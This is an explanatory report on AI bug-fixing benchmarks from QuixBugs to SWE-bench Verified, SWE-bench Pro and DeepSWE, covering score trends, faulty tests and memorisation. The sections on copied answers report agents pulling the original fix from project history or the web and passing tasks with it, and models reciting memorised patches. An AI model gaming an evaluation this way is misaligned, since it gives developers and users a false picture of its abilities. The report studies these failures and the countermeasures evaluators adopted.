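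Sobania and colleagues also marked strictly, not counting an answer that replaced the whole program with a working one, because it hadn't located the bug. Passing the tests would have been a weak standard on its own. In *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark*, Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2018) examined 64 patches, produced by older tools, that passed all the tests. Further checks ruled out 33 of these patches as fitting only those tests.

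One of the programs ChatGPT failed to fix in all four runs should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    else:
        return gcd(a % b, b)
```

The last line should be `return gcd(b, a % b)`. With the inputs 4 and 5, the remainder `a % b` is 4, so the faulty version calls itself with 4 and 5 again and never finishes. In a further conversation about this program, ChatGPT first said the code seemed correct. The researchers replied with these two inputs and Python's error message about too many nested calls. ChatGPT then explained the endless loop and wrote a working version.

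They repeated this with all 21 unsolved programs, giving at most one hint each, typically an input and the output it should produce. ChatGPT solved 12 more, bringing the total to 31 of 40 (77.5%). Three of the 12 needed no hint because the first answer was right this time, so hints account for 9 of the extra fixes. The 77.5% counts a program as solved if any of up to five first answers was right or if a hint led to a fix, so it overstates what a user would get from one conversation about each program.

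### What the hints contributed

A hint of this kind indicates that the program is faulty, shows what the program should do and gives the model another try. Other experiments from 2023 help to separate these three effects.

Telling ChatGPT that a program has a bug seems to help it a good deal. In the first study, its most common response was a request for more information, and the next most common was a statement that it could find no bug. In *Conversational Automated Program Repair* (Xia and Zhang, 2023), the first message stated that the code was buggy, and ChatGPT fixed 24 of 30 QuixBugs programs on the first try. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because Xia and Zhang left out ten programs whose tests were hard to describe and accepted any patch that behaved like the reference solution.

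The hints in this experiment came from a program rather than a person. After each attempt, the program ran the tests and sent the model one that had failed. ChatGPT's total rose to 27 after two tries and 28 after three. The content of the message mattered most for weaker models. CodeGen-2B, a small open model, produced test-passing patches for 20 programs when told only that its last patch was wrong, and for 26 when the message included the failing test. For Codex, which had up to 50 tries per program, the totals were 29 and 30.

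Repeated tries alone can fix many programs this short. *Keep the Conversation Going* (2023) describes ChatRepair, a system that gives ChatGPT test results and its own earlier patches. ChatRepair fixed all 40 QuixBugs programs, but ChatGPT also fixed them all without feedback when allowed a hundred or more tries. Feedback made a bigger difference on Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects. Of 255 bugs within single functions, ChatRepair fixed 114, while repeated tries without feedback fixed 80.

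A failing test shows that a program is wrong, but the model must work out why. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had models explain their errors before correcting them, and compared this with writing the same number of fresh programs. The gains were often small. With GPT-4 on APPS, ten first attempts followed by one repair each did 5% better than fresh programs alone, while two first attempts followed by ten repairs each did 3% worse. When a human programmer's explanation replaced GPT-4's, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. The main weakness was therefore diagnosing the error, and an automatic test could replace only part of a person's contribution.

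### Code that stands alone

Each QuixBugs problem gives the model a page of code or less. Even the Defects4J experiment, which used real projects, gave the systems the location of each bug. At the hire shop, the first sign of the missing day might be a customer's invoice. The fault could be in the invoice, the price list, the calendar or `rental_days`, and someone would have to search through all of them before using any of these repair methods. SWE-bench includes that search because it gives an agent a whole repository and a report of the problem.

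HumanEval leaves out the surrounding code, so none of its functions depend on other code in a project. A function that works out the charge for a rental would normally call `rental_days`, look up the tool's price and use the shop's existing format for money. If a model wrote its own day count instead, the new function might pass every test and still produce charges that don't match the invoices. *DevEval* (2024) examined 500 real projects and found that 73.8% of functions depend on other code in their project, with an average of 3.22 such dependencies each. *CoderEval* (2023) tested ChatGPT and two other models on functions from real Python and Java projects, and all three did substantially worse on functions that depended on other code than on standalone ones.

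## Fixing reported bugs in real projects, mostly in one file

The best score on SWE-bench rose from under 2% in October 2023 to 97% in September 2026. Most of the tasks behind the later scores are small fixes to a single file. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the most widely used version because of faulty tests and signs that models had memorised answers. Part of the rise may therefore not reflect skill at fixing bugs.

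### From an issue to a scored patch

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a GitHub issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of the pull request, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

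One of these tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue reports that Django's login code shouldn't query the database when there is no username. The original fix added two lines:

```diff
         if username is None:
             username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
+        if username is None or password is None:
+            return
         try:
             user = UserModel._default_manager.get_by_natural_key(username)
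```

The existing code checks a second place for the username and then looks up the user in the database. The new lines end the function before that lookup if the username or password is still missing.

An agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, but never the tests. Its patch must make the fail-to-pass tests pass and keep the pass-to-pass tests passing. For this task, a fail-to-pass test could try to log in without a username and count the database queries, and a pass-to-pass test could check that a user with the right password can still log in.

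An average SWE-bench repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The original fixes change 33 lines on average.

### SWE-bench Verified

Some of the 2,294 tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a setting has no effect, but the test requires a warning with the exact wording the developers chose while discussing the pull request. An agent that sees only the issue has almost no chance of producing that wording.

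OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each. It dropped a task if any reviewer found a serious problem with the description or the tests, which removed 68.3% of the tasks screened. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

The reviewers also estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer. They put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes and another 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). The original fixes change an average of 5 lines in the first group and 14 in the second. The estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

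About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and the rest are new features or refactoring. The range of projects is narrow. By Willison's count, 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django.

Ganhotra (2024), in *SWE-Bench Verified real-world SWE tasks*, counted the files that each original fix changes:

| Set of tasks | Fixes that change one file |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85.8% |
| Full SWE-bench | 75.1% |
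| SWE-bench training set | 49.7% |

The training set comes from 37 other Python projects and includes pull requests that didn't change any tests, so it is probably closer to ordinary development work. Brand and Denain think that requiring new tests favours small, isolated bugs, and that the screening removed vaguer issues. SWE-bench Verified therefore mainly tests whether a model can fix small, clearly described bugs in one file.

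### The rise in scores

| Date | System | Full SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, with files chosen by keyword search | 1.96% | – |
| May 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | 12.47% | – |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o in the best open-source harness | 16% | 33.2% |
| December 2024 | OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.4% | 53.0% |
| August 2025 | Best reported score | – | 74.9% |
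| February 2026 | Best reported score | – | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | – | 95.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | – | 97.0% |

Part of the rise comes from the change of benchmark. GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI tested it on SWE-bench Verified instead of the full set, because Verified has fewer impossible tasks and fewer long ones. But scores also rose steeply on each version of the benchmark. Monperrus (2026) notes in *The End of Code Review* that the best agents passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025.

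The June 2026 score comes from a table published by R&D World (2026), and the September score comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which runs nearly all its models in the same simple harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol were close behind Claude Opus 5, at 96.4% and 96.2%. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are near the maximum.

### How much code a model can read

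A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called its context length, is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A line of code has roughly 10 tokens, so a 1,000-line file has roughly 10,000. The first version of ChatGPT could handle only about 4,000 tokens, or 400 lines, including its own answer. It therefore couldn't fix a bug in a 1,000-line file unless the user knew which part to paste in.

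The models that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023 could read more:

| Model | Limit in tokens | Approximate lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 16,385 | 1,600 |
| GPT-4 | 32,768 | 3,300 |
| Claude 2 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

A 1,000-line file could fit in any of these models' context windows, but a whole project could not. The average SWE-bench repository would be about 4.4 million tokens, or 44 times Claude 2's limit, so a person or a program still had to choose what the model would read.

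ZDNET's *OK, so ChatGPT just debugged my code. For real* describes a 2023 example. The writer maintained software for the website system WordPress, with 153,259 lines of code in 563 files. A new function expected two values, and the line that called it seemed to supply both, but an error message showed that only one had arrived. After 15 minutes of frustration, the writer gave ChatGPT the function, the line that called it and the line that registered it with WordPress. Within seconds, ChatGPT found that the registration line also had to state how many values to pass on. Changing that number to 2 fixed the bug.

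The writer had included the registration line without suspecting it. When the writer asked again without that line, ChatGPT couldn't help. ChatGPT had explained the fault, but a person who knew the program had first narrowed 153,259 lines down to a few.

In the first SWE-bench experiments, a keyword search chose which files to show the model. Even with room for 27,000 tokens of code, it found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. As the limit rose from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the search included the right files more often, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. The model solved 4.8% of the tasks when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that needed changing, and 5.9% when they cut these files down to the lines around the change. Irrelevant code evidently lowered its score. But even with the right files, Claude 2 failed on more than nine tasks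 in ten, so context length can explain only part of the later progress.

### Tools and test results

In those experiments, the model had to write its patch in one go, without running anything. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, let models search the repository, edit files and run code. They compared three arrangements using the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 relatively self-contained tasks:

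| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Files from a keyword search, one answer | 2.7% |
| An agent with an ordinary command line | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% |

The biggest relative gain came from letting the model act and see the results, and the rest came from tools designed for a language model. SWE-agent shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time, keeps search results short and rejects edits that would introduce Python syntax errors. Showing the agent whole files instead lowered its score from 18.0% to 12.7%. An agent that can scroll and search doesn't need to read a long file in full, so file length became less of an obstacle even before models could read much more at once.

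Some tools made the agent perform worse. One search tool displayed results one at a time, as many programs for people do. The agent tended to go through every result until it ran out of money or room in its context window, and it solved 12.0% of the tasks, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool.

Running code also lets an agent check its work. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One task requires a one-line fix to a Django function that loses digits when it formats very precise numbers for display. Two agents using the SWE-agent harness took almost the same number of steps on it. The one with Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and checked it several times. The one with GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, made 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's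 tests.

Among the 19 agents, those that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks, and so did those that spent more of their steps on checking. This doesn't prove that checking caused the success, since stronger models may do more of it. One of the best agents solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing.

### Better models and reinforcement learning

The harness has become less important as models have improved. With SWE-agent as the harness, GPT-4 solved 22.6% of SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 66.6%. Switching to another harness, OpenHands, added 19.4 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude Opus 5 scored its 97% in September 2026 with a harness whose only tool is a command line, much like the one GPT-4 Turbo had used to solve 11% of SWE-bench Lite. Most of the progress since 2024 must therefore have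 come from the models.

There are exceptions. The open model Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in one harness and 34.9% in another, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model at this work. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Bug fixing suits this method because tests can score an attempt without a person reading it. The open model DeepSWE-Preview is Qwen3-32B trained this way on coding tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that Qwen3-32B solved 23.9% of SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE-Preview solved 34.4%.

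That comparison used the harness in which DeepSWE-Preview had trained, and the gain depended on the settings. When the researchers minimized the randomness in both models' output, the trained model scored 19.2%, slightly below the original's 22.3%. The leading companies publish few details of their training, so it is hard to tell how much of their models' progress comes from reinforcement learning and how much from larger models or better data.

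### Success by number of files and repair time

In December 2024, the ten best systems on SWE-bench Verified solved 55–61% of the tasks whose original fix changed one file, but only 8–25% of those whose fix changed several. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) found a similar pattern on newer issues. The agents it tested solved 48% of the tasks where the fix changed fewer than five lines in one file. They solved under 10% where the fix changed at least three files or more than 100 lines, and none where it changed seven or more files.

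Agents also often read very little of the project. In *RepoMirage* (2026), GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, and at most three in 88%. A high score in 2025 was therefore weak evidence that an agent could understand a whole repository.

Scores are now so high that agents must also be solving most of the benchmark's multi-file tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 tasks in September 2026. Even if all 15 were multi-file tasks, it solved 79% of the 71 in that group. By the same reasoning, it solved at least 96.5% of the 429 single-file tasks.

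Vals AI also breaks down its results by the reviewers' time estimates. These are some of the models, from older to newer:

| Model | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261 tasks) | 1 to 4 hours (42 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% |

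Models became good at quick repairs about a year before they became good at slower ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 could do most tasks estimated to take up to an hour but failed at most of the longer ones. The newest models do nearly as well on the longer tasks as on the shorter ones. Only three tasks are estimated to take more than four hours, too few to measure how well models do on tasks that long.

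No benchmark reports separate results for bugs in files under a thousand lines. These studies count the files and lines that a fix changes, not the length of each file. Some SWE-bench files are much longer than a thousand lines, including one of 3,093 lines from the mathematics library SymPy. Since agents solve nearly all the single-file tasks, they presumably do well on short files.

### How reliable the fixes are

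The repeated runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gave these results for two agents:

| Agent | Average success | At least once in five tries | All five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

Devstral-2, released in December 2025, could therefore solve about three-quarters of the tasks but only about half of them dependably.

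Very small differences can decide whether a fix works. In two runs on the same Django task, both using the setting with the least randomness, Qwen3-32B wrote the same text for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "search" and the other with "check". The first went on to search a single file and put the new code where it broke the program. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and succeeded.

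The strongest models were more consistent. OpenAI ran its model o3, released in April 2025, 64 times on SWE-bench Verified and found that it didn't solve 138 of the 500 tasks consistently. It solved the other 362 (72%) consistently, although OpenAI doesn't say how many failures a task could have and still count as consistently solved.

In mid-2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported an average solve rate of 96.0% over five trials. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of tasks that the model solved every time, but it must be between 80% and 96%. A 4% failure rate over five trials comes to 0.2 failures per task. If every failure fell on a different task, 20% of the tasks would have failed once, and the model would have solved the other 80% every time. If the same tasks failed in every trial, the model would have solved 96% every time.

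By the end of 2024, the best agents could fix most of these single-file bugs on an average try. By 2025, at least one model could fix most of them consistently, and by 2026 the best could consistently fix at least four in five. In all these figures, a bug counts as fixed if the patch passes the tests, which doesn't establish whether a maintainer would accept it.

### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

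On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised other developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark, citing faulty tests and memorised answers.

At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests were so narrow that they rejected correct patches. In one task, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that does the same job under another name fails. Other tests required fixes that weren't described in the issue. One issue describes a single bug in a SymPy function, but the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests check all of them.

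The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Brand and Denain's earlier estimate of 5–10%. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved consistently.

OpenAI tested for memorised answers by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task. Given the task's code name and a fragment of the issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django login fix shown above, including the condition that checks both username and password. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project's code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited the issue and the patch for a task from only its code name. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so its test shows that all three models had memorised some tasks but not how much this raised their scores.

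Earlier work had suggested the same thing. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) asked models to name the faulty file from the text of the issue alone. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) report that OpenAI's o3 got it right 76% of the time. Some issues contain clues to the file, but models did worse on projects outside SWE-bench, which suggests they partly relied on memory.

Faulty tests can also let bad patches pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch that breaks something covered by another test file can still count as a success.

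Agents can sometimes also look up the answer, because a repository's stored history may include the later fix. The research group Epoch AI deletes this part of the history and blocks internet access during its own tests, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### How much of the rise is real

Scores at the top of the range are the most doubtful. If about 82 tasks are close to impossible to solve from the issue alone, an agent without inside knowledge should score no more than about 84%. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 tasks, which must include at least 67 of the faulty ones unless the tests have changed since the audit.

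OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible, and memory is one likely explanation. One task's tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had introduced a setting with that name around version 4.1. But a strong model may also guess what a project's developers would do, and the engineers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks.

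It is also hard to tell a faulty task from a difficult one. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of their 19 agents solved, even though the original fix changed at most ten lines in one file. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution every time someone saves and reloads it on certain screens. The original fix makes the library save the correct value. The best agent tried to stop the doubling in the display code and edited four files. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents tend to treat the symptom instead of the cause. For some of these tasks, though, the tests may have accepted only one of several reasonable repairs. Claude Opus 5 has since left only 15 tasks unsolved, so it must have solved at least 40 of the 55 that none of the 19 agents solved. That could reflect better judgement or more memorisation of the original fixes.

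A score of 97% is therefore not good evidence of more skill than a score of 85%. Small gaps between leading models are even weaker evidence, since a single agent's score in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs.

The rise from 2% to around 80% is much harder to attribute to memorised answers or faulty tests. The projects and their fixes were already public when the early models were trained, yet those models failed on almost every issue. When given the right files, Claude 2 did about equally well on issues resolved before 2023 (4.9%) and those resolved from 2023 on (4.2%). The gain from 2.7% to 18.0% on SWE-bench Lite came from giving the same model better tools, so further memorisation can't explain it. The faulty tests that reject correct patches lowered scores in every year.

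New tasks provide a further check. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). Claude Opus 5 also scored 89.5% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. But those tasks come from public projects too, and Ganhotra notes that Anthropic's checks on an earlier model flagged some of them as possibly memorised.

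Stronger evidence comes from DeepSWE (a benchmark, separate from the model of that name), which has 113 tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. Anthropic's system card reports scores of 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores show that the best models can solve most of a set of substantial coding tasks without having seen the answers. They don't measure how much memorization helped on SWE-bench Verified, where scores are higher, because most of the tasks there are also shorter.

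## Changes that span several files

On SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes change one file, the best agents now solve nearly every task. New features and larger repairs often change several files, so the agent has to find every place the change affects and keep those places consistent. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests this kind of work, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Faulty tasks and copied answers make the later figure hard to interpret, and in a small test on private company code, the best system solved only 38.8% of the tasks.

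### One renamed field

Suppose the hire shop's program stores the price of each rental in a field called `charge`. The owner wants to record tax separately, so someone asks an agent to rename the field `net_charge`. The agent changes the file that creates rentals, but three other files use the old word:

```python
# rentals.py (already changed)
rental["net_charge"] = days * day_rate

# invoices.py
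amount = rental["charge"]

# reports.py
income = income + rental.get("charge", 0)

# tools.py
if drill["charge"] < 20:
    plug_in(drill)
```

The line in `invoices.py` now crashes on every new rental, so somebody will notice quickly. The line in `reports.py` uses 0 whenever the field is missing, so the monthly report still runs but leaves out the income from new rentals. In `tools.py`, `charge` means the battery level of a drill, and renaming it there would break code that works.

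One search finds all of these lines, but the agent has to read each one to see what it refers to. A search of the repository wouldn't find a spreadsheet on the accountant's computer that reads the same field. Tests help only with the places they cover. Since bug-fixing benchmarks usually give no partial credit, a patch that misses one place out of four can score the same as no patch.

Agents make this kind of mistake. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes an analysis by Datacurve, the startup behind the DeepSWE benchmark. In about two-thirds of the cases where Claude models missed a stated requirement, they had made a change in one place but not the matching change elsewhere. One project had two versions of the same engine, one that waits for each operation to finish and one that doesn't. Claude Opus 4.7 added the requested feature only to the version that waits.

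### SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains larger changes than SWE-bench Verified. Its 1,865 problems come from 41 repositories, including business applications and developer tools. The original patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and the benchmark excludes trivial edits of up to about ten lines. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

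| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Secret, for later checks on overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Startups' private code, with only the scores published |

The public and held-out parts use projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to avoid training on this code for legal reasons. But the code is still on the internet, so only the commercial part has a practical barrier against contamination.

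One task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue. The agent has to add Google Books as a fallback source for when Amazon has no data on a book. This means writing a function that fetches the data, connecting it to the server, and adding `google_books` to a list of accepted sources in another file. Without that entry, the program can fetch the data, but the import step won't recognise it. The agent also has to change two other files that complete unfinished records.

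For each problem, the agent gets a list of requirements that people wrote, based partly on what the tests check. The requirements for the Open Library task name the files, the new function and the list of sources. The agent still has to make the change across several files, but it doesn't have to find most of the places to edit itself.

When the agents weren't given the requirements and the names that the tests expect, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions with different names or behaviour. Agents overlooking things listed in the requirements may also explain some of it.

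Even with the list, scores fell sharply as the number of files grew. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still solved more than 10% of the tasks that involved at least ten files, while open models solved almost none. Only 20 to 30 tasks were that large, so these figures are rough.

The researchers also had GPT-5 classify the failures. Claude Opus 4.1 submitted a patch in 511 of its failed attempts. About half of these patches were wrong or incomplete, and another 31% contained syntax errors. Only 5% failed because the model edited the wrong file, so it usually found the right part of the project but made an inadequate change.

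### From 23.3% to 80.3%

Deng and colleagues reported that GPT-5 had the best score, 23.3%, when SWE-bench Pro launched in September 2025. Leading models were scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified at the time. Eight months later, the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* attributes this score to Claude Fable 5, using a harness chosen by the model's developer.

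Part of the early rise came from how the researchers ran the test. In runs limited to 50 steps and $2 per task, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6%. In the main results of a later version of their paper, Deng and colleagues report 42.7% for the same model and mention no cost limit. GPT-5's score rose from 25.9% to 41.8%. These gains are larger than the difference between most consecutive generations of models.

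Scores on the commercial part also rose, although nobody outside the startups and Scale AI, the company that built the benchmark, could have seen the code. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 17.8% of these tasks in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 later solved 47.1%, only 4.8 points below its score on the public part. The gap was much larger for other models. Wombatech reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the public part and 23.4% on the commercial part. A good score on public projects therefore did not reliably predict how well a model would do on a company's own code.

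### OpenAI's audit

The July 2026 audit that led OpenAI to stop recommending SWE-bench Pro covered the 731 public tasks.

An automated filter first checked the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could access the repository and run its tests examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 faulty tasks, or 27.4% of the public part. In the other, five experienced software engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 faulty ones, or 34.1%.

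OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults the filter missed would add to the total.

OpenAI sorted the problems into four kinds:

| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct patches fail because they differ from the original in some detail |
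| Underspecified description | Patches fail for lacking something the agent couldn't reasonably infer |
| Tests with low coverage | Incomplete patches pass |
| Misleading description | Patches that follow the instructions fail |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description, again from Open Library. The description asked for a single space, but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

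Tests with low coverage have the opposite effect. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, describes one from the forum software NodeBB. The agent had to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. A patch could therefore pass without making the requested change. The same audit found a task from the project Flipt with a test that expects the wrong answer. It checks whether 3 is "not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects "false".

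OpenAI's engineers chose low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Agents may find it harder to notice what a test leaves out than to find a test that rejects good work.

### Copied answers

As on SWE-bench Verified, agents could also display the original fix from the project history with a single command, then copy it into their own patches.

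Datacurve checked a sample of runs for copied fixes. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied the fix in more than 12% of the runs reviewed. Copying accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's successes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied the fix.

In mid-June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents for this reason and replaced it with DeepSWE. The Decoder reports that the change raised GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73.

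Copying was even more common in a test by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Hyrax (2026) reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes used a fix retrieved from the project history or the web. When Cursor blocked the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That drop is much smaller than the share of successes that used a retrieved fix, so the model could evidently have solved most of those tasks without copying.

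### What a score of 80% means

A score of 80.3% on the public part means the model passed 587 tasks and failed 144. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are faulty, and the other 482 are sound, the model passed at least 338 of the sound tasks, or 70%. Faulty tasks alone therefore can't account for most of the rise from 23.3%.

By the same count, at least 105 of the passes were on faulty tasks. Some of these may be good patches that happened to match an unstated requirement. Others may be incomplete patches that passed weak tests, or copies of the original fix.

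It isn't clear how much copying contributed to the 80.3%. Wombatech lists a developer-reported score of 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is lower than the 73.0% Cursor measured with the history blocked. If Anthropic tested Fable 5 the same way as Opus 4.8, copying probably added little to its score. The best models in mid-2026 could therefore probably complete well over half of these changes by themselves if they had a detailed list of requirements. The scores are too uncertain to show whether a model with 80% is better than one with 75%.

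### DeepSWE

DeepSWE avoids several of these problems. Its 113 newly written tasks involve 91 open-source repositories in five programming languages. The project histories contain no fix to copy, and the agents work without internet access. Epoch AI notes that people wrote each task's checks by hand to test what the program does, regardless of how the patch implements it.

Datacurve published these comparisons with SWE-bench Pro:

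| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Average lines added | 120 | 668 |
| Average files changed | 5 | 7 |
| Average length of instructions | 4,614 characters | 2,158 characters |
| Correct patches rejected | 24% | 1.1% |
| Wrong patches accepted | 8.5% | 0.3% |

The error rates come from an AI judge's review of 30 tasks from each benchmark, and Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result. But Datacurve's finding that SWE-bench Pro often rejects correct patches agrees with OpenAI's audit.

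When DeepSWE came out in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, GPT-5.4 scored 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54%. These are strong results, given that the changes were more than five times as long as those in SWE-bench Pro and the instructions less than half as long. They also don't depend on memorised or copied fixes.

Weaker models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE. For a model at that level, success on moderately large changes with detailed instructions didn't extend to longer changes with brief ones.

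The instructions also affected how agents checked their work. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 added and ran their own tests in more than 80% of their DeepSWE runs, without being asked. On SWE-bench Pro, they did so in only 28% and 18% of runs, respectively. The standard instructions for SWE-bench Pro told agents not to modify the tests, which apparently discouraged them from adding their own. Adding tests less often may have lowered their scores.

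Scores on DeepSWE have risen more slowly since its launch. On an updated version of the benchmark, LLMReference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists a score of 74.3% from an Anthropic system card of November 2026, though it also lists higher scores. The benchmark has few refactoring tasks, few in which the agent must locate a bug, and none in Java or C++. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the firm replaced DeepSWE in October 2026 with FrontierCode, which assesses whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change.

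### What makes a task hard

A change to seven files is usually longer than a change to one, and it may address a harder problem. Two studies from 2026 examined which properties of a task are associated with failure.

Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, ran three Claude models and three Qwen models on 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, a total of 14,922 runs. For each task they measured how evenly the original patch spreads its changes over the files it touches. If the patch changes $n$ files, and $p_k$ is the share of changed lines in file $k$, the measure is

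$$H=-\frac{1}{\log_2 n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_k\log_2 p_k$$

The score for how evenly a patch's changes are spread across files is 0 if the patch changes only one file and 1 if it changes each of its files equally. A patch with 90 changed lines in one file and 10 in another scores 0.47. A patch split evenly between two files and one split evenly among ten both score 1, so the researchers separately measured how many of the project's folders a patch reaches.

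All six models succeeded more often on tasks whose changes were less spread out. The study compared seven properties of the original patches, including how many other parts of the program depend on the code and how often people had recently changed it. For every model, how evenly the changes were spread had the strongest association with the outcome. That association ranged from 0.23 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, so there were many exceptions to the pattern.

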